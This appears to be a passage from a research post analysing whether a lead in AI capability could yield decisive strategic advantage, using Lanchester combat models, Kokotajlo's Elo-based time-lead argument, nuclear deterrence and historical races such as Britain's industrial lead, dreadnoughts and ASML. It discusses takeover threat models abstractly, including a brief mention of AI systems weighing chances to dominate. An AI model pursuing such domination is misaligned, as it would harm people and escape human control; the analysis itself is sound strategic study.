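Numbers matter so much because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In Lanchester's example, 1,000 men fight two groups of 500 equally good men, one group at a time. The larger force loses 134 men in the first battle and 159 in the second, so 707 survive. If the two groups had fought together, the sides would have been equal.

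*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which a force with half as many units as its enemy loses even though each unit is three times as effective. To win, it would need units more than four times as effective. In the same model, a leader with a tenth as many drones as its rival would need each drone to be more than 100 times as effective. So if a takeoff improves designs faster than factories can build them, a large lead in research may not make up for a rival's larger industry.

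Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's law as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which m is infinite and the stronger side always wins. A wider ratio then only reduces the winner's losses. Between forces of equal quality, the winner loses 58% of its units if it starts with 10% more than its enemy, 13% if it starts with twice as many, and 0.5% if it starts with ten times as many.

The square law often fits real battles poorly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the law predicts the German force at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, less accurately than the average does. MacKay reports that researchers who fitted more flexible versions to different battles found very different exponents. He also explains why the law might not apply when one force is small but technologically superior. If that force has plenty of targets and its enemy struggles to find any, the enemy can't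 make full use of its numbers, and doubling them may only double the enemy's strength.

*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price) uses data from several air campaigns to conclude that air combat doesn't follow the square law either, and that it differs between attack and defence. In the first half of 1944, for example, the outnumbered German air force shot down 2,216 aircraft over Germany by day and lost 2,010. An outnumbered defender that can hide its forces may need only to frustrate the attack, so a ratio of total forces can overstate the leader's advantage.

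### Kokotajlo's case for time

In 2019, Kokotajlo used the Elo rating system from chess to compare historical powers. In chess, a player who is 400 points ahead has about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points ahead of Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points behind the rest of the world combined. He also compared powers across time, putting Germany in 1939 about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910.

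He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought a 30-year lead would probably not have been enough for much of history before the Industrial Revolution. From this he conjectured that when technological progress speeds up, the time lead needed for domination shrinks in proportion.

The ratio form gives the same result if strength grows exponentially. A time lead of s at a growth rate of g gives a ratio of exp(gs), so the leader's odds of winning are exp(mgs) to one. The time lead needed for given odds is therefore

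s = ln(odds) / (m · g)

Suppose m is 2 and strength grows by 4% a year. Odds of ten to one, which correspond to 400 rating points, then require a lead of about 29 years. If strength grows ten times as fast, the required lead falls to 2.9 years, and at 100 times as fast, to about three and a half months. These figures are close to Kokotajlo's, so his argument for measuring a lead in time is compatible with a contest that depends on ratios.

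In the difference form, the required lead time shrinks as the leader grows, even if its growth rate never rises. With k = 1, odds of ten to one require a gap of 2.3 units. A leader with a strength of 20 that grows by 4% a year needs a lead of about three years for that gap. Once its strength reaches 200, it needs a lead of only three and a half months, because it now adds ten times as many units a year.

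### Objections to the comparison with 1910

One commenter doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered even western Europe in 1910. Its army depended on trade, and Europe's industry in 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality, so the commenter expected the tanks to run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or could have adapted its economy within a year or two. He later allowed that the commenter might be right, and called himself "just an armchair general".

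The same commenter cited the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of a roughly 30-year gap. Most of the serious weapons in Afghanistan came from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989. The United States still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure what this implied for AI. The example at least suggests that a lead big enough to win battles may be too small to control a country.

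Other commenters pointed out that size matters as well as time. Kokotajlo's examples are large countries, while an AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the world's current output. A company 30 years ahead is also much weaker than a country with the same lead. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to power. Hernán Cortés ruled Mexico three years after landing there with, by Kokotajlo's rough guess, less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income.

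In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, someone asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and suspected that a model based on ideas would be better. He thought such a model would have strong support if the lead in years needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in ideas discovered per year. As in his model of hoarding, a fixed lead in ideas amounts to fewer years when discovery is faster.

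A lead in ideas is an absolute gap, so it could give a different answer from the ratio form. If the stock of ideas grew at a steady percentage rate, the number discovered each year would rise, so the time lead needed to be decisive would keep shrinking if the contest depended on the gap, but stay the same if it depended on the ratio. Nobody seems to have compared the two over such a period, which would require estimates of how far ahead a country had to be at different times.

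### Weapons that a bigger lead can't cancel

A much weaker country can still deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive and reach their targets. Suppose the follower has 200 warheads and the leader won't attack if it expects more than 50 to get through. The leader has to destroy or intercept at least 75% of them. Improving from 60% to 70% wouldn't change its decision, but improving from 70% to 80% would remove the deterrent. If the follower had 1,000 warheads, the leader would have to stop 95%. Having ten times as many warheads as the follower helps the leader only if the extra warheads increase the share of the follower's warheads it can stop.

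A wider capability ratio might still help the leader indirectly, if better AI let it find hidden weapons or build better defences. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons among the "superweapons" that AI might make possible. To defeat the follower's nuclear deterrent, these would have to work against nearly all of its weapons, and the leader would probably have little chance to test them first.

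One commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 argument imagined an AI worth 1,000 rating points in a nuclear war, which would give its owner odds of more than 300 to one of winning. The commenter still thought the first country to get such an AI probably wouldn't risk a strike. A rating measures only the chance of winning, and a country could win a nuclear war but lose several cities.

If domination requires a particular technology, the leader's opportunity begins when it acquires that technology and may end when the follower acquires it too. The length of that opportunity is the time lead. Another commenter expected several AI systems to have such opportunities at different times, but thought the systems might not act because they wouldn't be sure of winning.

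### How long it takes to use a lead

An advantage has to last as long as the action it is needed for. Suppose the leader is ten months ahead, and its plan to disarm a rival takes four months of research and eight months to build and deploy the equipment. The plan takes twelve months in total, so the rival catches up before the leader can finish.

If research becomes ten times faster but building and deployment don't, the plan takes 8.4 months, so a leader that is still ten months ahead can finish in time. But if the follower's research also speeds up tenfold and the lead shrinks to one month, the leader can complete only a small part of the plan. If building and deployment sped up tenfold as well, the whole plan would take 1.2 months, and a one-month lead would cover the same share of it as a ten-month lead did before the speedup.

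A commenter on Kokotajlo's review noted that turning ideas into working capability is unusually easy in software, but that a strategic threat eventually has to involve something other than software. A lead of a few weeks might be long enough for a cyberattack that needs no new equipment, but probably not for an invasion or a new missile defence system, unless robots could build the equipment much faster than people do today.

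In a long war, replacing losses can matter more than the ratio of forces at the start. Horwood and colleagues note that American aircraft flew about 50,000 effective combat sorties in Europe in 1943 and about 560,000 in 1944, while Germany was running short of pilots and fuel. Britain was outnumbered in the air in 1940, but a steady flow of reinforcements let it keep fighting. If a war lasts longer than the leader's time lead in technology, the leader also needs enough industry to keep fighting after its rival catches up.

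### What each measure implies about a faster takeoff

The table compares the three measures in five cases from the earlier models.

| What happens in the takeoff | Capability ratio | Absolute gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every process, including copying, runs ten times faster | Same at each stage | Same at each stage | A tenth as long |
| AI research feeds on itself strongly, without copying | Grows | Grows | Stays the same |
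| Discovery speeds up but copying doesn't, in Nelson and Phelps's model | Grows | Grows | Shrinks |
| Everyone discovers faster, but the leader gets most of its ideas from public sources | Shrinks | Grows slightly | Shrinks |
| Progress slows down near a ceiling | Shrinks towards 1 | Peaks, then shrinks | Stays the same |

The three measures can therefore give different answers for the same race. In the earlier example of hoarded ideas, the leader starts with 200 ideas and its rival with 110. After a year at ten times the normal pace, they have 500 and 400. In the ratio form with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 65% to 56%. In the difference form, with k at 0.01 per idea, it rises from 71% to 73%. The time lead falls from three years to four months. If it takes a year to defeat the rival, the leader had enough time at the start but no longer does, even though its lead in ideas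 has grown from 90 to 100.

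## What past accelerations in technology did to leaders

Britain's lead over Germany in the nineteenth century grew by one measure and shrank by another. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's industry per person on an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. The table uses his figures as the textbook publisher Macmillan reproduces them. The time leads come from interpolating between his dates.

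| Year | Britain | Germany | Capability ratio | Absolute gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 8 | over 50 years |
| 1830 | 25 | 9 | 2.8 | 16 | over 80 years |
| 1860 | 64 | 15 | 4.3 | 49 | about 67 years |
| 1880 | 87 | 25 | 3.5 | 62 | 50 years |
| 1900 | 100 | 52 | 1.9 | 48 | about 48 years |
| 1913 | 115 | 85 | 1.4 | 30 | about 35 years |

Between 1830 and 1860, Germany fell fewer years behind Britain, but Britain's relative lead grew by half. Nelson and Phelps's model produces this pattern when the frontier speeds up but copying doesn't. Britain's relative lead peaked around 1860 and its absolute lead around 1880. By then, its lead in years had been shrinking for decades.

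The acceleration behind these figures was slow by the standards of AI forecasts. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity rose by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of the world's manufactured goods rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, according to Bairoch's figures in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Its manufacturing output rose 15-fold relative to the rest of the world's. But Britain's share never reached a quarter, and in Davidson's model a country needs more than half to outgrow the rest of the world.

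### Britain's attempt to stop copying

Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or luring skilled workers abroad (Jeremy, 1973, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*). Under a 1785 law for Ireland, anyone who recruited textile workers to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. In the mid-1820s Parliament began letting skilled workers leave, and in 1843 it dropped the last controls on exporting machinery.

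The laws failed to keep textile technology in Britain. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island with machines based on a design that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811.

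Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used government records to show that Britain's export controls grew more contradictory and harder to enforce. An unsigned blog post about his research, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, says that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught. It also says that technical knowledge was moving from craftsmen's heads into machines and blueprints, and that British policy didn't keep up. British critics of the controls included Charles Babbage, who complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that they sacrificed machine makers to protect machine users.

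Even people who got hold of a machine found it hard to copy. In 1783 a spinning mule, then the newest kind of spinning machine, reached Philadelphia, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. In the 1820s, British engineers disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy a machine. The London toolmaker Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French could build the new textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought a copyist needed a full-size machine rather than a model. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated foreign workshops, which didn't yet have precision tools like his.

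The bans may have slowed copying a little. Germany was furthest behind while they were in force, but it was also divided into small states with their own customs barriers, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much the bans contributed to its lag.

### How the United States and Germany overtook Britain

Britain lost its lead at different times on different measures. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industrial workers already produced 50% more than British ones in 1870, and twice as much by the First World War. On Bairoch's index, the United States passed Britain in industrial output per person only after 1900. Germany passed Britain in output per industrial worker by 1901 and in share of world manufacturing by 1913. Yet *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (Crafts, 2020) reports that German output per person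 was still only 74% of the British level in 1913, up from 56% in 1871.

Crafts attributes most of Germany's gain to catch-up. Moving workers from farms to more productive jobs added about 0.36 percentage points a year to German productivity growth, compared with 0.06 points in Britain, which had fewer farm workers left to move. Britain, the leader, also slowed down, with growth in output per hour falling from about 2.1% a year before 1873 to 0.8% after 1899, while Germany's rose to 1.9%.

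Catch-up doesn't explain why Germany led in new industries such as chemicals. According to Crafts, Britain's main weakness was in research and training. In 1910, British universities had 3,000 science and technology students, compared with 25,000 at German universities. Between 1883 and 1913, Britain's share of the patents that foreigners took out in the United States fell from 35% to 23%, while Germany's rose from 19% to 34%.

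The United States had a much larger home market and cheaper energy, which made it worthwhile to develop methods that didn't suit British factories. Crafts doubts that any policy would have let Britain keep up. He also rejects much of the traditional story that complacent British managers clung to old technology. Most cotton firms, for example, were right to keep their spinning mules because switching would not have been profitable, which is how the leader's firms behave in Brezis and colleagues' theory of leapfrogging.

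### Countries that got the technology but used it less

Britain, Germany and the United States all became rich, but most of the world did not keep pace. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) examines why. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000.

Their data on 25 technologies measure separately how many years each technology took to reach a country after its invention and how intensively the country then used it, for instance how many telephones it had relative to the size of its economy. The table shows the values implied by their fitted trends for technologies from the start and end of the period.

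| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Years from invention to arrival, Western countries | 37 | 11 |
| Years from invention to arrival, other countries | 79 | 14 |
| Difference in years | 42 | 3 |
| Intensity of use outside the West, compared with the West | 55% | 24% |

Measured by when technologies arrived, the West's time lead almost disappeared. Its relative lead in income nearly quadrupled over roughly the same period. (The internet took six years on average to reach a country after its invention. ChatGDP treats this as poor countries' delay behind rich ones, which overstates how late they were.)

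Comin and Mestieri simulated the two groups of countries after 1765 to find out how much each lag mattered. They assumed that annual growth at the technological frontier jumped from 0.2% to 2% that year.

| What changes in the simulation | Growth in the income ratio by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Only the frontier speeds up | 2.1-fold |
| The frontier speeds up and arrival times converge | almost none |
| The frontier speeds up and intensity of use diverges | 3.5-fold |
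| All three | 2.95-fold |
| Actual history | 3.9-fold |

The first row shows the effect of a fixed time lead. Non-Western countries started about 42 years behind, and an extra 1.8% growth a year for 42 years multiplies income by about 2.1. Faster diffusion would have almost completely cancelled this effect if poorer countries had also used the new technologies as intensively as before. They didn't, which is the main reason the gap kept growing in the twentieth century.

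Comin and Mestieri conclude that the spread of technology explains about 75% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries. They trace the leaders' advantage to more intensive use of technology, but don't try to explain why intensity of use diverged. In Sytsma's model, a follower that matches the leader's AI but can't run as much of it falls behind in the same way.

### Warships that made old fleets obsolete

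A navy's lead consists largely of ships it has already built, and a new kind of ship can wipe out their value. For a long time this rarely happened. HMS *Victory* was 40 years old when it served as Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar in 1805. In 1858, a British officer visiting the shipyard at Toulon saw the French building *La Gloire*, a steam-powered warship with iron armour. French officers believed that wooden battleships would be obsolete within ten years, and by 1870 those ships were gone (Breemer 2011, *The Great Race*).

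The French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans argued in 1822 that Britain would keep its advantage for as long as naval power depended on numbers of ships. He proposed small armoured steamers with guns that fired explosive shells. He expected Britain to copy them, but thought France would still gain because steamers needed fewer experienced sailors, and Britain had far more such sailors than France.

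He was wrong about the sailors, since experienced crews became even more important. Britain also copied quickly. It completed its own armoured ship, HMS *Warrior*, in 1861, about a year after *La Gloire*, and gave it an iron hull where the French ship had a wooden one. According to Breemer, France usually innovated in this period and Britain followed fast. France's head start was too short to overcome Britain's greater capacity to build ships.

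In 1906 Britain made its own fleet obsolete with HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines that made it faster than any of them. Navies soon measured their strength in dreadnoughts. That count started near zero for every navy, so Germany could compete even though it had been far behind in older battleships. Its first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after Britain's. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and similar fast battlecruisers and Germany had about 17, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

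Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore have modelled mathematically whether a leader should introduce such a ship. In a later article, *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017), Blanken argues that the United States could hold back rivals by slowing some of its military research.

An invented example shows when this might work. Suppose the leader has 40 battleships and builds four a year, and the follower has 16 and builds three. Then a new type of battleship makes all older ones worthless, and the side that didn't introduce it builds nothing useful until it has copied the design.

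| Who introduces the new type | Time the other side needs to copy it | Leader's ships after eight years | Follower's ships after eight years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 72 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Leader | 1 year | 32 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Leader | 3 years | 32 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Follower | 1 year | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Follower | 3 years | 20 | 24 | 0.8 |

The leader does better by holding back the new type if the follower would copy it within about two years and wouldn't have invented it anyway. If the follower is about to introduce it, the leader does better by going first. In the long run the ratio approaches 1.33 in every row, because that is the ratio of the two sides' building rates and the original fleets matter less over time.

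Britain was probably right to go first. The United States had authorised two battleships of a similar design before work on the *Dreadnought* began, and Japan was building one too, so Britain's old fleet would have lost its value within a few years anyway. Germany also needed almost three years to respond, partly because it had to redesign its ships.

The example suggests that an AI leader has more to lose from a new approach if its lead rests only on what it has already built, such as chips suited to today's methods, than if it can also build faster than its rivals.

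### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons were a much sharper jump. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had the force of a few tons of explosive. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons, and the first full American thermonuclear test, in November 1952, had the force of about 10 million tons.

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American fission bomb, because even with stolen plans it had to build the industry to make the fissile material. It matched the American thermonuclear weapon within three years.

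The second jump, to the hydrogen bomb, briefly gave the United States an enormous relative lead. In late 1952 its largest test was over 200 times as powerful as the largest Soviet one. By the end of 1955 the ratio had fallen to about 9. The remaining gap mattered less than it might seem, because a bomb with the force of one or two million tons of TNT can already destroy most cities.

By common estimates, the United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union had five. In 1965 they had about 31,000 and 6,000. The American stockpile had gone from 60 times the size of the Soviet one to 5 times, while the absolute gap had grown from about 300 warheads to 25,000. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States.

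The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance, partly for practical reasons. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The United States built most of its arsenal after the monopoly ended. American leaders also had little desire for another war, so the case can't show what a leader with more weapons and fewer scruples would have done in the same four years.

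### How ASML pulled away from Nikon

ASML has kept its lead in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Japanese company Nikon was the world leader in the early 1990s, but ASML has led since 2002 and is now the only company that mass-produces machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest circuits, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Strategising for Success in Winner-Take-All Industries*.

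ASML's success didn't require a sudden acceleration, since chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits at a fairly steady pace for decades. The article, which summarises a formal model of two competing firms, attributes that success to the importance of technical knowledge in lithography. Technical knowledge can serve any number of customers, so the firm with the best knowledge gains more from improving it than its rival does, which is a case of increasing dominance. When factory capacity matters more, a second firm with its own factory can do well because each factory can make only so many products.

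Knowledge that goes out of date quickly adds to the effect. If know-how loses 30% of its value every year, a firm that stops investing for two years keeps only about half of it, and a follower has to spend heavily just to stay where it is. Rushing doesn't solve the problem, because developing a technology in half the time usually costs more than twice as much per year.

The investments also became too large for either firm to pay for from its own profits. In 2012 ASML's largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in it and helped fund its research. A follower would therefore have had to match the customers' funding as well as ASML's own spending.

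It is unclear how long ASML's lead in lithography will last, since Nikon once led too. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* says China's lithography industry is perhaps a decade behind but catching up rapidly. The INSEAD article warns that the same forces can work against a leader when the technology changes, as when computing moved away from IBM's mainframes.

### What the cases share, and what they leave out

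In the races between states, being first mattered less than having more resources. France built the first armoured warship but lost its lead to Britain's shipyards, and Britain industrialised first but lost its lead to America's larger market. Each head start lasted only until a rival with enough money, workers and suppliers had learned to do the same thing. ASML leads lithography today but was not the first company in the field. An AI developer with a few months' lead and fewer chips than its rivals would be in France's position, unless it could use its lead to get more chips.

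The length of a lead also depended on what a rival had to reproduce. Britain could copy an armoured ship in about a year because it already had the ironworks and engine builders. The Soviet Union needed four years to copy a bomb whose design it had stolen, and China has spent much longer trying to reproduce ASML's network of specialised suppliers. This pattern applies better to the industrial growth that Davidson and Kokotajlo debate than to software, since someone who steals a trained model and has the chips to run it can use it immediately.

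Four races between states are a very small sample. Even if half of all such leaders went on to dominate permanently, a sample of four would include none of them about one time in 16. The four races also aren't independent, because three of them involve Britain, and they are famous partly because the rivals were close.

Britain's industrial lead over weaker followers widened. On Bairoch's index, Britain had 1.4 times as much industry per person as India in 1750 and 57 times as much in 1913. India and China together made over half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and less than 8% in 1900. Britain never dominated Germany or the United States, but by 1900 it ruled India, which had fallen much further behind. The British conquest of India began before most of the industrial gap opened, so the gap was not its only cause.

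None of these accelerations came from research that sped itself up as much as AI forecasters expect AI research to. Better machine tools helped engineers make better machines, but people still did the inventing, and a British inventor in 1860 could not think many times faster than a German one. Followers therefore always had researchers as capable as the leader's, which a follower in a fast AI takeoff might lack.
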